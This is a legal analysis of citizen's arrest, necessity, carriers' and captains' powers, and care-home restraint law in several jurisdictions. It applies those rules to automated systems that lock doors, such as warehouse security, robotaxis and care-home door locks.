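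Some official guidance sets a lower standard for citizen's arrests. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office, in *Citizens Arrest*, advises police that probable cause is enough for misdemeanors too, and cites three Court of Appeal decisions. The Orange County Sheriff's Department's *Constitutional Policing Update* (2024) treats probable cause as the only requirement for a felony arrest, although section 837 requires that someone actually committed the felony. This guidance may be adequate for an officer deciding whether to accept a prisoner, since California protects officers who do so. But it is poor advice for the person who made the arrest, because the Court of Appeal cannot overrule *Cervantez*.

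Section 24A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* governs arrests by private citizens in England. It covers only indictable offences, meaning those serious enough for a jury trial, such as theft and burglary. Anyone may arrest a person who is committing such an offence, or whom they reasonably suspect to be committing one. If an indictable offence has already been committed, anyone may arrest the person who committed it or a person they reasonably suspect of it.

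The arrester must also reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary to stop the person from injuring anyone, being injured, causing loss of or damage to property, or making off before a constable can take over. It must appear to the arrester that a constable cannot reasonably make the arrest instead. The section excludes offences of stirring up racial or religious hatred.

*R v Self* (1992), which the Court of Appeal decided on similar earlier wording, concerned attempts to arrest someone for a crime that turned out not to have happened. Graham Self, a detective constable, left a Woolworths store with a 79-pence chocolate bar in his pocket. A store detective followed him and saw him throw it under a car. Self fought off a sales assistant and a passing motorist who tried to arrest him.

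The jury accepted that he might have forgotten the chocolate and acquitted him of theft, but convicted him of assaulting the two men to resist arrest. The Court of Appeal quashed those convictions. Without a theft, the two men had no power to arrest him, however suspicious he looked. Whether their arrest in October was lawful therefore depended on a verdict the following July.

The English rule is less strict when a crime seems to be in progress, because reasonable suspicion is then enough. The narrow difference between "is committing" and "has committed" can decide a case. The table assumes the arrester acted honestly and on reasonable grounds.

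| The arrester's mistake | California | England |
|---|---|---|
| A serious crime happened, but someone else did it | Not liable | Not liable, if the arrest was necessary and no constable could make it |
| The arrester suspected a past crime that never happened | Liable | Liable |
| The arrester suspected a crime in progress that was not happening | Liable | Not liable, on the same two conditions |
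| A minor offence happened, but not in the arrester's presence | Liable | Liable, unless the offence is indictable |

Section 494 of the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) lets anyone arrest a person they find committing an indictable offence, or someone they reasonably believe has committed an offence and is fleeing from people with authority to arrest them. A property owner, or a person the owner has authorized, may also arrest someone they find committing any criminal offence on or in relation to the property. They may make the arrest within a reasonable time afterwards if they reasonably believe the police cannot feasibly do so. The words "find committing" seem to leave little room for mistakes, although Canada's Supreme Court has read similar words in the police power to mean "apparently committing".

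### Telling the person, using force and calling the police

California's *Penal Code section 841* (Public.Law) requires an arrester to tell the person about the intention to arrest them, the reason, and the authority for it. The arrester can skip this when he reasonably believes the person is in the middle of an offence, or when he is chasing the person straight after one. If the person asks which offence the arrest is for, the arrester must answer.

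Courts don't require particular words for a citizen's arrest. In one California case from 1969, it was enough that a citizen took a man by the arm and told him he was going to call the police. In *Moses Adler v Crown Prosecution Service* (2013), the English High Court accepted an arrest by an off-duty officer who never used the word "arrest" but explained that he was holding a man because he had seen him smash a car window. Leaving out the reason is more serious. In *Alexis Karalis v Chief Constable of Derbyshire Constabulary*, a man succeeded on one part of a false imprisonment claim because a constable had told him that he was under arrest but not on what grounds. A private arrester in England, however, doesn't have to state what is obvious.

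The arrester may use reasonable force, which in practice means no more than it takes to hold the person. Courts have considered the separate question of whether an owner can leave a device to use force in their absence in old cases about traps.

The last condition is that the arrester must hand the person over promptly. Section 847 of California's Penal Code, reproduced in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Arrest by private person*, requires the arrester to take the person to a magistrate or hand them to a peace officer "without unnecessary delay". Canadian law requires delivery "forthwith". In England, the House of Lords held in *John Lewis and Co Ltd v Tims* (1952) that the arrester must take the person to a justice or a police station as soon as he reasonably can. Lord Porter added that an arrester must already be persuaded of the suspect's guilt and cannot hold him while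 looking for more evidence, whereas the shopkeeper's privilege allows detention to investigate.

In California, a person who makes a citizen's arrest remains responsible for it after calling the police. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, officers who take custody of the suspect are continuing the citizen's arrest rather than making their own, and they can't be liable for it even if it was wrong. They can release the suspect if they see no grounds for a complaint.

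A company can make an arrest without meaning to. In California, courts may infer that a citizen has arrested someone through the police if the citizen summoned an officer, reported the offence and pointed out the suspect. An automatic alert that sends a video clip, a description and a live location does something very similar. In England the company would probably only be giving information, as the store detective did in *Davidson*, but in California it risks being treated as the arrester, at least for a misdemeanor that the officers did not see.

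### Georgia and New Zealand go opposite ways

Georgia's citizen's arrest law, which dated from 1863, allowed a private person to arrest an offender if the offence happened "in his presence or within his immediate knowledge", according to Justia's *§ 17-4-60. Grounds for Arrest* (2020). In February 2020 three white men chased Ahmaud Arbery, a 25-year-old Black man who was out running near Brunswick, and one of them shot him dead. The men relied on the law as a defence, as WABE's *Repeal Of Georgia's Citizen's Arrest Law Heads To Governor's Desk* reports. The legislature repealed it in 2021 with support from both parties, and a jury convicted all three men of murder later that year.

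Georgia's repeal left in place narrower powers to detain for shops, restaurants, weight inspectors who check trucks, and licensed guards. A shop must reasonably suspect theft or certain related frauds, but the text from the Georgia General Assembly lets a licensed guard detain someone "when needed in the performance of his or her business", with no list of offences. A licensed company that runs robot dogs would therefore have broader power to detain people than the apartment owner who hires it. Anyone who isn't released must be handed to an officer, along with any belongings the guard has taken.

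New Zealand, by contrast, has expanded its citizen's arrest powers. A law passed on 6 August 2026 allows people to intervene to stop any offence under the country's Crimes Act at any time of day, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes law enhancing citizens' arrest powers* (2026). Some of the earlier powers, including those for thefts worth less than NZ$1,000, applied only between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Lynch (2026), in *Retail crime advocate welcomes expanded citizen arrest powers*, dates the change to 7 August.

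Kris Gledhill, a law professor in Auckland, points out in *New citizen arrest powers a can of worms* (2026) that citizen's arrest in New Zealand is strictly a defence and not a power. He writes that the arrester must find the person committing the offence, and that reasonable suspicion is no defence if there was no offence. An arrester who gets this wrong could face a kidnapping charge, which carries a maximum of 14 years in prison. A child under ten can't commit an offence in New Zealand, so a guard who holds a nine-year-old for stealing sweets may have no defence.

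Two provisions of the New Zealand Parliament's *Crimes Amendment Bill* (2025) matter for machines. The first gives "physical or mechanical restraints" as examples of permitted force, as long as the force is necessary. The second requires the arrester to contact the police as soon as practicable and follow all their directions, including any direction to release the person. An arrester who fails to do so without a reasonable excuse loses the defence. Many arrests may end in release, because Retail NZ expects that stretched police would usually tell people to let the offender go (*Citizen's Arrest Provisions Not A Solution To Retail Crime*, 2026).

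### Testing the conditions against a machine

These laws give the power to a "private person", a "person other than a constable" or "any one". Software is not a legal person, so it can't be the arrester. The company that runs it usually can, since general definitions in California and England extend the word "person" to companies. But several of the conditions depend on what the arrester believes, and a company believes things only through its people. Under section 24A the arrester must believe that the arrest is necessary, and it must appear to them that no constable can make it. If no employee knew that anyone was in the building, it's hard to see who held those beliefs.

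California's second ground is the exception because it lets a citizen arrest anyone who has committed a felony, whatever the citizen believes. It gives an operator its best argument when its machine catches an actual felon, although a judge could still hold that an arrest requires a human to decide to arrest that particular person.

Technology has strained the presence requirement more than any other condition for a citizen's arrest. Californian courts require the offence to be apparent to the arrester's senses, but the arrester does not have to stand next to the offender. Point of View's *Citizens' Arrests*, an article from the Alameda prosecutors, reports that courts apply this test liberally.

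In *People v. Lee* (1984), a guard at a clothing store saw Marcia Lee carry five items into a fitting room. Lee came out with three and put them back on the racks, and the guard found only one left in the room. The guard arrested Lee outside and found the missing item in her purse. The fitting room door had been closed, so the guard had not seen Lee hide anything, but the court held that the theft had still taken place in the guard's presence.

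In *In the Officer's Omnipresence*, Lanuti (2021) thinks that vandalism a police officer watches on a live feed is likely to count as committed in the officer's presence, though the question would be new in most places. The opposing argument is that the presence requirement has traditionally meant physical presence at the scene. Recordings are weaker grounds for presence than live feeds. A federal appeals court declined to find that an officer who watched part of a shoplifting video had met New Hampshire's presence requirement. The question was still unsettled enough in January 2026 for the El Segundo Police Department in California to circulate a bulletin about it, *Is Viewing Video Acceptable Probable Cause for A Misdemeanor Arrest* (2026).

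A remote worker who watches a man pocket goods on a live feed therefore has a good argument in California. If she opens the feed after an alert and sees him leaving with a full bag, she has to rely on the reasoning in *Lee* and explain why what she saw pointed to a theft in progress. If nobody looked, only a sensor detected the offence, so it was not apparent to any person's senses. Georgia's old phrase "immediate knowledge" would have suited remote guards better, but the state abolished it just as they were becoming common.

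Announcing an arrest is easier to automate than answering questions about it. A loudspeaker can state, in several languages, that the company is arresting the person, for what offence and on what authority. In California, a person who asks what offence he is supposed to have committed is entitled to an answer, and a recording that repeats "remain where you are" doesn't give one. A conversational system could, but only if it had the right offence, which requires a person or system to have worked out what he did.

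The delegation cases don't support letting an operator authorize arrests in advance with a rule such as "lock the doors if anyone enters after ten". In *Green v. DMV* (1977), a man named Baughn followed a driver he thought was drunk to her home, was afraid to drag her out of the car alone, and fetched the police. The court treated the arrest the police made as his. But Baughn had seen the offence and decided to arrest her before he delegated anything. An operator who writes a rule before an intruder arrives doesn't yet have the power to arrest that intruder, and so can't delegate it. Canada's statute does let an owner authorize someone beforehand, but the authorized party must be a person and must find the offender in the act.

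### The empty warehouse

Suppose a warehouse is unattended at 2 a.m. and no employee is watching the cameras. Software detects a person in the footage, locks the doors, and phones the police two minutes later with a recorded message.

In the first case, the person is a burglar who forced a side door and is filling a bag with phones. In California, entering a warehouse intending to steal is burglary, which prosecutors can charge as a felony, and that is enough to treat it as a felony for arrest purposes. The operator can therefore rely on the second ground, that the person actually committed a felony, whether or not the crime happened in its presence or it had reason to suspect him. It would have to prove the burglary, but the footage should do that. If the police arrive after ten minutes, the burglar's only serious remaining argument is that no person arrested him.

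That argument is much stronger in England. Section 24A requires someone to have believed that the arrest was necessary and that no constable could make it, even when the burglar is guilty. A supervisor who opened the feed could form both beliefs in seconds, since a man with a bag of phones would be gone before any officer arrived. If nobody was watching, the operator's arrest may be unlawful, though the burglar's damages would probably be tiny.

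The two-minute gap is not too long, but the reason for it matters. If the system uses the time to check whether its alert is correct, it is holding someone while looking for evidence, which Lord Porter said an arrester may not do. The operator would be safer to check the alert before locking the doors, or to call the police at once.

If the police take ninety minutes to arrive, the burglar's arrest does not automatically become unlawful. The duty is to avoid unnecessary delay, and an operator that has called promptly cannot make a patrol car come faster. There is also no magistrate to take him to at that hour. But the operator has to keep trying. If it makes one call and then stops monitoring the building, a court could easily find it responsible for some of the delay. An operator that only plays a recorded message also won't hear the dispatcher's reply. If the dispatcher says that nobody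 is coming and the man should be let go, the arrest no longer has a purpose and the doors should open. In New Zealand, the operator would lose its defence if it ignored that instruction without a reasonable excuse.

Suppose the person is a delivery driver with the wrong address. He found a loading door open, walked in with a parcel and is looking for someone to sign for it. He has committed no felony and very probably no offence at all, so all three Californian grounds fail. If this was an arrest, it was unlawful from the moment the doors locked, even if he looked like a burglar on camera. Whether the police took ten minutes or ninety does not affect liability, but it greatly affects damages.

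The operator would do better to argue that it did not arrest the driver but only detained him to investigate under the *Collyer* privilege, which forgives a reasonable mistake about a threat to property. A recorded announcement of "you are under arrest" would badly damage that argument, even though the same warning would help the operator against the burglar. Even without the announcement, the privilege covers only a reasonable investigation. A remote worker with a speaker could have learned who the driver was within a minute or so, so holding him in silence for ten minutes is hard to justify, and for ninety minutes impossible.

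An English operator is more likely than a Californian one to have a defence for detaining the driver, provided that somebody was watching. A supervisor who sees a man carrying a box through a dark warehouse has reasonable grounds to suspect a theft in progress, and section 24A protects her even though she is wrong. The protection would probably last only until she learned the truth. If she suspected instead that he had stolen something earlier and was now hiding, she would have no defence under *Self*.

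The driver may also force the door to get out, and the company might want him prosecuted for the damage. But the Court of Appeal quashed Self's convictions for fighting off two men who had no power to arrest him, and a driver who broke a lock to end an unlawful detention would have a strong defence too.

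## Holding someone for their own safety or for the safety of others

An operator whose machine holds someone for safety has to rely on defences developed for people who pulled strangers out of danger, kept order on ships or looked after patients. These defences suit machines better than the rules on detaining shoplifters do, since preventing injury is often the real reason a machine holds someone. They usually stop applying as soon as the danger has passed or somebody better placed can take over.

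### Defence of others and emergency care

Defence of others excuses force against a person who is about to hurt someone else. Under section 76 of the Second Restatement, the defender must reasonably believe that the threatened person would have a right to defend himself and that stepping in is necessary to protect him. The defender can then do whatever the threatened person could have done. Confining an attacker for a minute is usually milder than hitting him, so a court that would excuse hitting him should also excuse confining him.

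Defence of others can sometimes justify holding a rider whom the *Collyer* privilege doesn't cover, such as one who throws bottles at cyclists. If he shouts that he is getting out to beat up one of the cyclists, the operator can reasonably keep the doors shut until the cyclist has gone. But if he has only thrown bottles, closing the windows and driving away ends the danger, and the operator can't use this defence to keep him inside for the police. It would have to justify that as a citizen's arrest.

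Section 892D of the Second Restatement excuses someone who acts without consent in an emergency to prevent harm, if there appears to be no time to ask the person (or anyone entitled to decide for him) and no reason to think he would refuse. Suppose a rider slumps in his seat and doesn't answer a remote worker, who sends the car to the nearest hospital. An apparent emergency is enough, even if the rider was only asleep. If he wakes on the way and asks to go home, the operator knows that he refuses and can no longer rely on this section. Section 892D therefore does little to justify holding someone who is trying to get out.

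English law is similar. In *Re F* (1990), a House of Lords case about a woman who could not consent to an operation, Lord Goff wrote that a person may act for someone with whom he cannot practicably communicate if he does what a reasonable person would do in the other's best interests. He may not override the known wishes of someone who can form them rationally. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* covers the common case where care staff do not yet know whether someone has capacity. If the person is acting erratically, staff may restrain them as briefly and as little as possible until they can assess the person's capacity. The same approach would suit a remote worker dealing with a rider who might be drunk, concussed or merely angry.

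### Necessity, and the captors who meant well

Unlike emergency care, necessity can excuse holding a person who protests. Some criminal codes contain a specific version of it. New York's Penal Law, for example, lets anyone use the physical force they reasonably believe they need to stop another person from committing suicide or seriously injuring himself. In civil cases, judges have mostly had to work out the limits themselves, as Judge MacLaughlin did in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), after a family had abducted its son.

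In August 1982 William Eilers, 24, and his pregnant wife Sandy left a clinic in Winona, Minnesota. Relatives were waiting outside with "deprogrammers" whom the couple's parents had hired to get them out of a strict religious group. Security men grabbed Eilers, who was on crutches, forced him into a van and carried him to a top-floor room with boarded-up windows. After a violent struggle they handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days. He escaped after five and a half days by jumping out of a car taking him to Iowa for further deprogramming.

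The family said they believed he was suicidal, because he had written to his grandmother that demons were telling him to kill himself. But a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him three weeks before the abduction and told the relatives there were no legal grounds for confining him.

MacLaughlin held that good motives were no defence to false imprisonment, so the captors needed to prove necessity, which had three requirements:

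1. They reasonably believed that there was a danger of imminent physical injury to Eilers or to others.
2. They held him only for as long as it took to get him to the proper authorities.
3. They used the least restrictive means of preventing the harm.

MacLaughlin doubted that the captors met the first requirement but assumed it in their favour. They plainly failed the other two. They could have handed Eilers to the police, started civil commitment proceedings or found him professional psychiatric help, but in five business days they tried none of these. They also hid him from police officers who were searching for him. MacLaughlin declined to set a time limit, because the right period depends on the circumstances, but he thought the case clear enough to decide liability without the jury.

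MacLaughlin was decided by a federal trial judge applying Minnesota law, so it binds no other court. But the decision drew partly on criminal cases from California and Colorado, and an operator would be wise to plan for all three requirements. The operator can meet the second by calling for help as soon as the doors lock. The third is harder to meet if the machine can only lock the doors, because the operator chose a design with no milder option. Having a remote worker talk to a distressed rider is less restrictive than locking the doors, and a company that employs nobody to do this will struggle to show that it used the least restrictive means.

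If a rider tells the remote worker that she is going to kill herself when she gets out, an operator that keeps the doors closed, stays on the line and calls the emergency services at once probably has the defence. It probably loses the defence if it drives her around for two hours while waiting for a supervisor to approve the call.

### The school bus that went to the police station

The closest American precedent for a vehicle that takes its passengers to the police is *Sindle v. New York City Transit Authority* (1973), which involved a school bus. According to Judge Jasen's opinion, 14-year-old James Sindle boarded a Transit Authority bus carrying 65 to 70 students around noon on 20 June 1967, the last day of term at his Staten Island junior high school. Some of the students broke lights, windows, ceiling panels and poster frames, though there was no evidence that Sindle joined in. The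 driver, Mooney, told the students off at least once. At Annadale station he let several of them out, inspected the damage and announced that he was taking the rest to the St George police station.

The driver closed the doors and drove past several usual stops. A few students jumped from a rear side window when the bus slowed for a turn, and more jumped at another turn, all apparently unhurt. Sindle had his legs, head and shoulders out of a window when the bus turned off its normal route and its right rear wheels hit the kerb. He jumped or fell, and the wheels ran over his midsection.

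Sindle and his father dropped their negligence claim and went to trial on false imprisonment alone. The trial judge refused to let the defendants argue that the detention was justified and excluded all their evidence of justification. Sindle won $500 for mental anguish and $75,000 for his injuries, and his father won $6,547. New York's highest court unanimously ordered a new trial because the defendants should have been allowed to try to prove justification.

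For the new trial, Jasen explained that restraining someone is generally lawful if the purpose is to stop that person from injuring others or damaging property in the restrainer's lawful possession, and if the restraint is reasonable in the circumstances and in its time and manner. A school bus driver has a duty to take reasonable measures to protect both his passengers and the bus. In judging whether he acted reasonably, a court should consider at least the need to protect the people and property in his charge, his duty to help find and catch whoever did the damage, the manner and place of the events, and whether he had other practical options.

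Jasen's test is more generous to the person in charge than MacLaughlin's in *Eilers*. Jasen did not require a danger of physical injury, since damage to the bus also counted, and he treated helping the police as a legitimate reason for the driver's conduct. But he did not decide whether Mooney had acted reasonably. Mooney held everyone still on the bus, including students who had broken nothing, and a jury might well have thought he should have let them off at their stops.

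The last factor, whether there were other practical options, should worry a robotaxi company most. Mooney was driving dozens of excited teenagers and presumably had no phone. A robotaxi operator has cameras, a speaker and a line to the police, and can usually park the car and open the doors, so it would have more trouble than Mooney showing that it had no practical alternative. It also lacks part of his authority, because Jasen compared the driver with parents and teachers, who may use reasonable force to discipline children in their care. A company that drives pupils to school under a contract might claim some of that authority, but one carrying adults home from a bar could not. In a 2015 case over the confinement of a plaintiff's son, a New York appeals court cited *Sindle* and refused to dismiss the claim, because the privilege depends on the confinement being reasonable in its duration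 and manner.

Jasen wrote that a person who is unlawfully confined must take reasonable care for his own safety when he escapes, and that getting out of a moving vehicle without a compelling reason was negligence in itself. If the jury found that Sindle had acted unreasonably by putting himself in the window, he could recover nothing for his bodily injuries, leaving him with the $500. New York changed this all-or-nothing rule in 1975, and juries there now reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault. This is closer to *Hicks v Young*, where Hicks lost half of his damages for jumping out of the taxi. A rider who jumps because the car is filling with smoke has a compelling reason and should lose nothing.

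### Captains of ships and aircraft

Ships' captains, known in law as masters, have long had the power to confine people on board. The leading case is *Hook v Cunard Steamship Co* (1953). Hook, a lounge steward on the *Queen Elizabeth*, spent a night confined after a passenger's daughter accused him of indecent assault, according to Case Judgments' *Hook v Cunard Steamship Co Ltd*. Under that case, a master may confine someone if he believes, with reasonable cause, that this is necessary for order and discipline or for the safety of the ship, or of people or property on board.

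An Australian court applied this test to a cruise ship passenger in 2022. *Here comes the Hook*, a note on the case by the law firm Kennedys, describes how the captain of a Royal Caribbean ship confined a passenger named Rawlings in November 2016 on suspicion of sexually assaulting an 18-year-old passenger. Two days later, the company's security department on shore recommended releasing him on condition that he stayed away from her and her family. The captain kept him confined for three more days until the ship reached Sydney, and prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him. The trial judge thought the last three days were unlawful and awarded him A$97,344. The appeal court disagreed and dismissed his claim because the captain had believed the confinement was still necessary and the advice from shore was only guidance.

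Parliament has set an even lower threshold for restraint on British ships. Section 105 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, in *Part IV Safety*, lets a master restrain anyone on board for as long as it "appears to him necessary or expedient" for safety or good order. Read literally, the section does not require reasonable grounds, though a judge would probably not protect a master who acted in bad faith.

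Aircraft commanders get their powers from the Tokyo Convention of 1963. Article 6, set out in *The Extradition (Tokyo Convention) Order 1997* (1997), applies when a commander has reasonable grounds to believe that someone on board has committed, or is about to commit, an offence or an act that endangers safety or good order. The commander may then take reasonable measures, including restraint, that are necessary to protect safety or keep order. The protocol that later amended the Convention, published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, keeps the words "reasonable grounds". Article 10 gives immunity to those who act within these powers. Kreindler's *Standard of Care When Airlines Remove or Refuse to Board Passengers* notes that this immunity extends to the airline, the crew and passengers who help.

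The judges in *Eid v. Alaska Airlines, Inc.* (2010) disagreed about how closely a court should examine a captain's grounds for acting against passengers. In September 2003, nine passengers, most of them Egyptian, were flying first class from Vancouver to Las Vegas. By their account, which the federal appeals court had to accept at that stage, a flight attendant began shouting at the group after one of them, a man in his 60s with a bad back, stood up to stretch. An American passenger sitting with them saw no misconduct. The attendant phoned the cockpit and said she had "lost control of the first-class cabin". The captain diverted to Reno without asking any questions or looking through the cockpit window, and he wanted the passengers arrested. Police and security officials quickly cleared them to fly, but he refused to take them back.

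The airline argued that it should be liable only if the captain had been "arbitrary and capricious", a test that another appeals court had applied to domestic flights. Chief Judge Kozinski, for the majority, rejected this because the treaty requires "reasonable grounds", and he thought a jury could find that the captain had none. Judge Otero, dissenting in *Eid v. Alaska Airlines, Inc*, objected that judging pilots in hindsight would put passengers and crew at risk. In May 2011 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Eid*. Otero's concern is reasonable when a captain has seconds to act and cannot check what he has heard, but it is less persuasive when the captain could have asked the attendant what had happened.

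### Whether a driverless-car operator has any of these powers

The rules on ships and aircraft don't directly apply to a robotaxi operator. Section 105 applies to the master of a United Kingdom ship, and article 6 to an aircraft commander between boarding and the opening of a door for disembarkation. Section 3.08 of the Model Penal Code, which protects people with special responsibility for others from criminal liability, comes closer. A person responsible for the safety of a vessel or aircraft may use force that he believes necessary to prevent interference with its operation. A person "authorized or required by law to maintain order" in a vehicle, train or other carrier may use force that he believes necessary to do so. Force used to keep order in a carrier must not be meant to cause death, serious injury or extreme distress, or be known to create a substantial risk of it. On a vessel or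 aircraft, deadly force must be justified under the Code's other rules.

The phrase "by law" is the obstacle for a robotaxi company, because a permit to carry passengers doesn't obviously appoint anyone to keep order in the car. A remote worker could more easily fit New York's version, which covers "a person responsible for the maintenance of order in a common carrier". Even then, these rules concern criminal liability and don't automatically defeat a civil lawsuit.

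The operator could still argue by analogy to the older powers, but those powers exist because people on a ship or plane cannot get off or be handed to the police right away. Rawlings was confined for five days because the ship was at sea and the captain could not hand him to the police. An airliner has to land before anyone can get off. A taxi in a city can usually pull over within a minute or two, and a patrol car may not take much longer to arrive, so the analogy supports only a short confinement where the car cannot safely stop.

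A captain is also on board and can look at what is happening. A remote worker is more like the captain in *Eid*, who relied on a single phone call. If a robotaxi sends her a "passenger disturbance" alert and she locks the doors without opening the camera feed, she has acted without checking, as he did, though he at least had the word of a human witness.

The company's best legal basis for holding a passenger is probably its duty as a carrier. As Kozinski noted, common carriers, which are businesses that carry any member of the public, owe their passengers the highest degree of care. Courts may well treat robotaxis as common carriers. Jasen connected the bus driver's power to restrain with his duty to protect, and a robotaxi company could make the same argument if one passenger attacks another. But that argument justifies only as much restraint as a reasonable carrier would need, and the traditional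 remedy for a troublesome passenger is to put him out. California's Civil Code lets a carrier eject a passenger who breaks its lawful rules, with as little violence as possible and at a usual stopping place or near a house. A company that could have let a rider out on a safe street will struggle to justify locking him in.

### A rider who wants to get out on the freeway

If a sober rider tells a robotaxi doing 65 miles an hour in the middle lane of a freeway to let her out immediately, keeping her in the car until the next exit is easy to defend. Stopping in a live lane could kill her and the drivers behind, and taking the next exit holds her as briefly as possible. Her consent to the ride and this defence both end at the first safe stopping place.

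The answer is less clear if the car has broken down on the shoulder and the rider wants to walk to an exit ramp she can see a quarter of a mile ahead. The operator can easily justify locking the doors on the traffic side if a door on the other side opens, but locking all of them is much harder to defend. She is an adult who understands the danger, and American courts have not settled how far a stranger may protect such a person from a risk she has chosen to take. The captors in *Eilers* said they feared a suicide, and New York's statute applies to someone about to kill or seriously injure himself. Walking along a shoulder is dangerous, but it doesn't obviously fit either description. Pedestrians are often banned from freeways, so she may be committing an offence, but that doesn't give the company a general power to keep her in the car.

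The operator has a better argument for holding the passenger if her leaving would endanger other people, for example if she would have to run across four lanes at night and drivers would swerve to avoid her. Defence of others doesn't fit well because she isn't attacking anyone, but necessity covers danger to others as well as to her. If she is drunk or confused, the operator can also argue that she can't weigh the risk, and can hold her long enough to get help. If the cabin is filling with smoke or another passenger is threatening her, staying inside is more dangerous and the doors have to open.

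The length of the hold matters too. Keeping the doors shut for two minutes while a line of trucks passes is sensible, but forty minutes waiting for a tow truck is much too long for a sober rider who wants to leave, particularly if nobody has called the highway patrol.

The company has a financial reason to lock the doors anyway, since a death on the freeway would cost it far more than a claim for confining a rider for forty minutes. A safer design would give the rider a loud warning, directions to get out on the side away from traffic, and a working manual release. A rider who ignored the warning and got hurt would probably bear much of the blame, and the company would not have confined her.

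### Nursing homes in the United States

Care homes hold people for their own safety every day, and that motive has not always protected the homes from liability. In Big Town Nursing Home v. Newman (1970), a Texas appeals court upheld a finding of false imprisonment against a home that kept a 67-year-old man for 51 days. Newman had Parkinson's disease and other illnesses, and his nephew had taken him there. The admission papers stated that the home would not keep him against his will. When he decided to leave after a few days, staff stopped him from phoning for a taxi, locked up his clothes and moved him to a wing with patients who had dementia or addictions. He walked out several times. Staff brought him back each time and eventually fastened him into a chair. The home knew that no court had ordered his confinement.

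Federal rules now forbid most of this. A nursing home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, may not restrain residents for discipline or for the convenience of staff. It may use a restraint only to treat a resident's medical symptoms. It must then choose the least restrictive option, use it for the shortest time and keep reviewing whether the resident still needs it.

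Federal guidance for nursing home inspectors defines a physical restraint as any method or device attached or adjacent to a resident's body that the resident cannot easily remove and that restricts movement. Its examples include a chair placed so close to a wall that the resident cannot get up. A care robot parked against a wheelchair has the same effect, even if it never touches the resident. The ban on restraining residents for staff convenience could also cause problems, because many homes will buy such machines to manage with fewer night staff. If a home's budget papers give that reason, a resident's lawyer could use them as evidence.

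### The English rules and the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (vLex, 2005) covers people who cannot make a particular decision because of a condition such as dementia. Under section 5, a carer must first take reasonable steps to find out whether the person has the capacity to decide. If the carer then reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity and that the action is in the person's best interests, the carer is no more liable than if the person had been able to consent and had consented. Section 5 does not excuse negligence.

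Section 6, on the limits to *Section 5 acts*, adds two conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the person being restrained (P), and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA s6 text* defines restraint to include any restriction on P's liberty of movement, "whether or not P resists". The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and putting a seat belt on them. Locking a door also counts. Section 6 covers only harm to the person restrained, so a home that shuts a resident in his room because he hits his neighbours has to rely on defence of others or common-law necessity.

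Carers can't use sections 5 and 6 alone to deprive someone of their liberty, a concept in the Act taken from article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Doing so normally requires an order from the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity, or an official authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which apply in hospitals and care homes. A narrow exception covers vital treatment while a court considers the case. How much a home can do without outside permission therefore depends on where restraint ends and deprivation of liberty begins.

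From 2014, under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cheshire West*, people who could not consent to their care were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, even if they were happy there. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage." By one estimate, more than 400,000 people across the United Kingdom met this test.

On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 2014 decision. Lord Sales and Lady Simler (2026) wrote in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* that the 2014 test was too crude and went beyond the European case law. Courts must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, and how and why staff apply them. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still give valid consent if they understand enough of their situation to show that they are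 happy with it. The judges discussed the case of Mihailovs, a Latvian man who lived in two care homes. The European court found that he had been deprived of his liberty in the first, which he kept trying to leave, but not in the second, which was more open and where he said he was satisfied.

The government's guidance on the *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), published two weeks later, lists locked doors as one of many restrictions to consider. Under the guidance, attempts to leave are a sign of objection, and compliance is not automatically consent. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their fear is understandable, since fewer authorisations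 mean fewer independent checks. Sales and Simler replied that other laws still protect these residents, including the duty to act in their best interests.

The ruling did not change the law of false imprisonment. The Supreme Court had already decided in Jalloh, the night curfew case, that imprisonment at common law is a separate concept from deprivation of liberty, as 39 Essex Chambers' *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* explains. A locked door can therefore imprison a resident even if she is not deprived of liberty under article 5. The home then needs sections 5 and 6 as its defence, and will rely on them far more often than before June 2026.

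### A door that stays locked at night

An 84-year-old woman with dementia lives in an English care home. Staff found her on the main road in her nightdress twice last winter. The home installs a door system that recognises her wristband and locks the front door when she approaches between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the same hours as the curfew in *R (on the application of Jalloh (formerly Jollah)) v Secretary of State* (Doughty Street Chambers).

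If a care home's door system is set to lock when a resident tries to leave at night, it probably doesn't imprison her while she sleeps. In a 1998 case about an autistic man in Bournewood Hospital, most of the Law Lords held that he was not imprisoned merely because staff would have stopped him if he had tried to leave. The European Court of Human Rights later found that he had been deprived of his liberty, but that is a separate question under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If the resident walks to the door at 2 a.m. and it locks, she is confined to the building and the home needs a legal defence.

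The care home has a good defence under sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 if someone has assessed whether the resident can decide for herself about going out at night. Her two incidents on the road are strong evidence of likely and serious harm, and locking one door for eight hours is proportionate if nothing milder would work. A sensor that wakes a member of staff, who could walk with her in the garden, might be milder. A home that locks in every resident with a dementia diagnosis, without considering each one individually, has a much weaker defence.

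Whether it also needs an official authorisation depends mostly on how she reacts. If she tries the handle, goes back to bed and is otherwise content, she is probably not deprived of her liberty under the 2026 ruling. If she pulls at the door and cries every night, she is objecting, and the home should ask the local authority for an authorisation. The system logs every attempt, so a manager who never reads the log could hardly claim that the resident seemed settled.

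The lock must also let everyone else out. Section 5 protects carers only in relation to people who lack capacity, so a resident who has capacity and wants to go out at midnight has a claim if the door keeps him in and nobody comes to open it. The home must comply with fire rules, whatever the Act allows.

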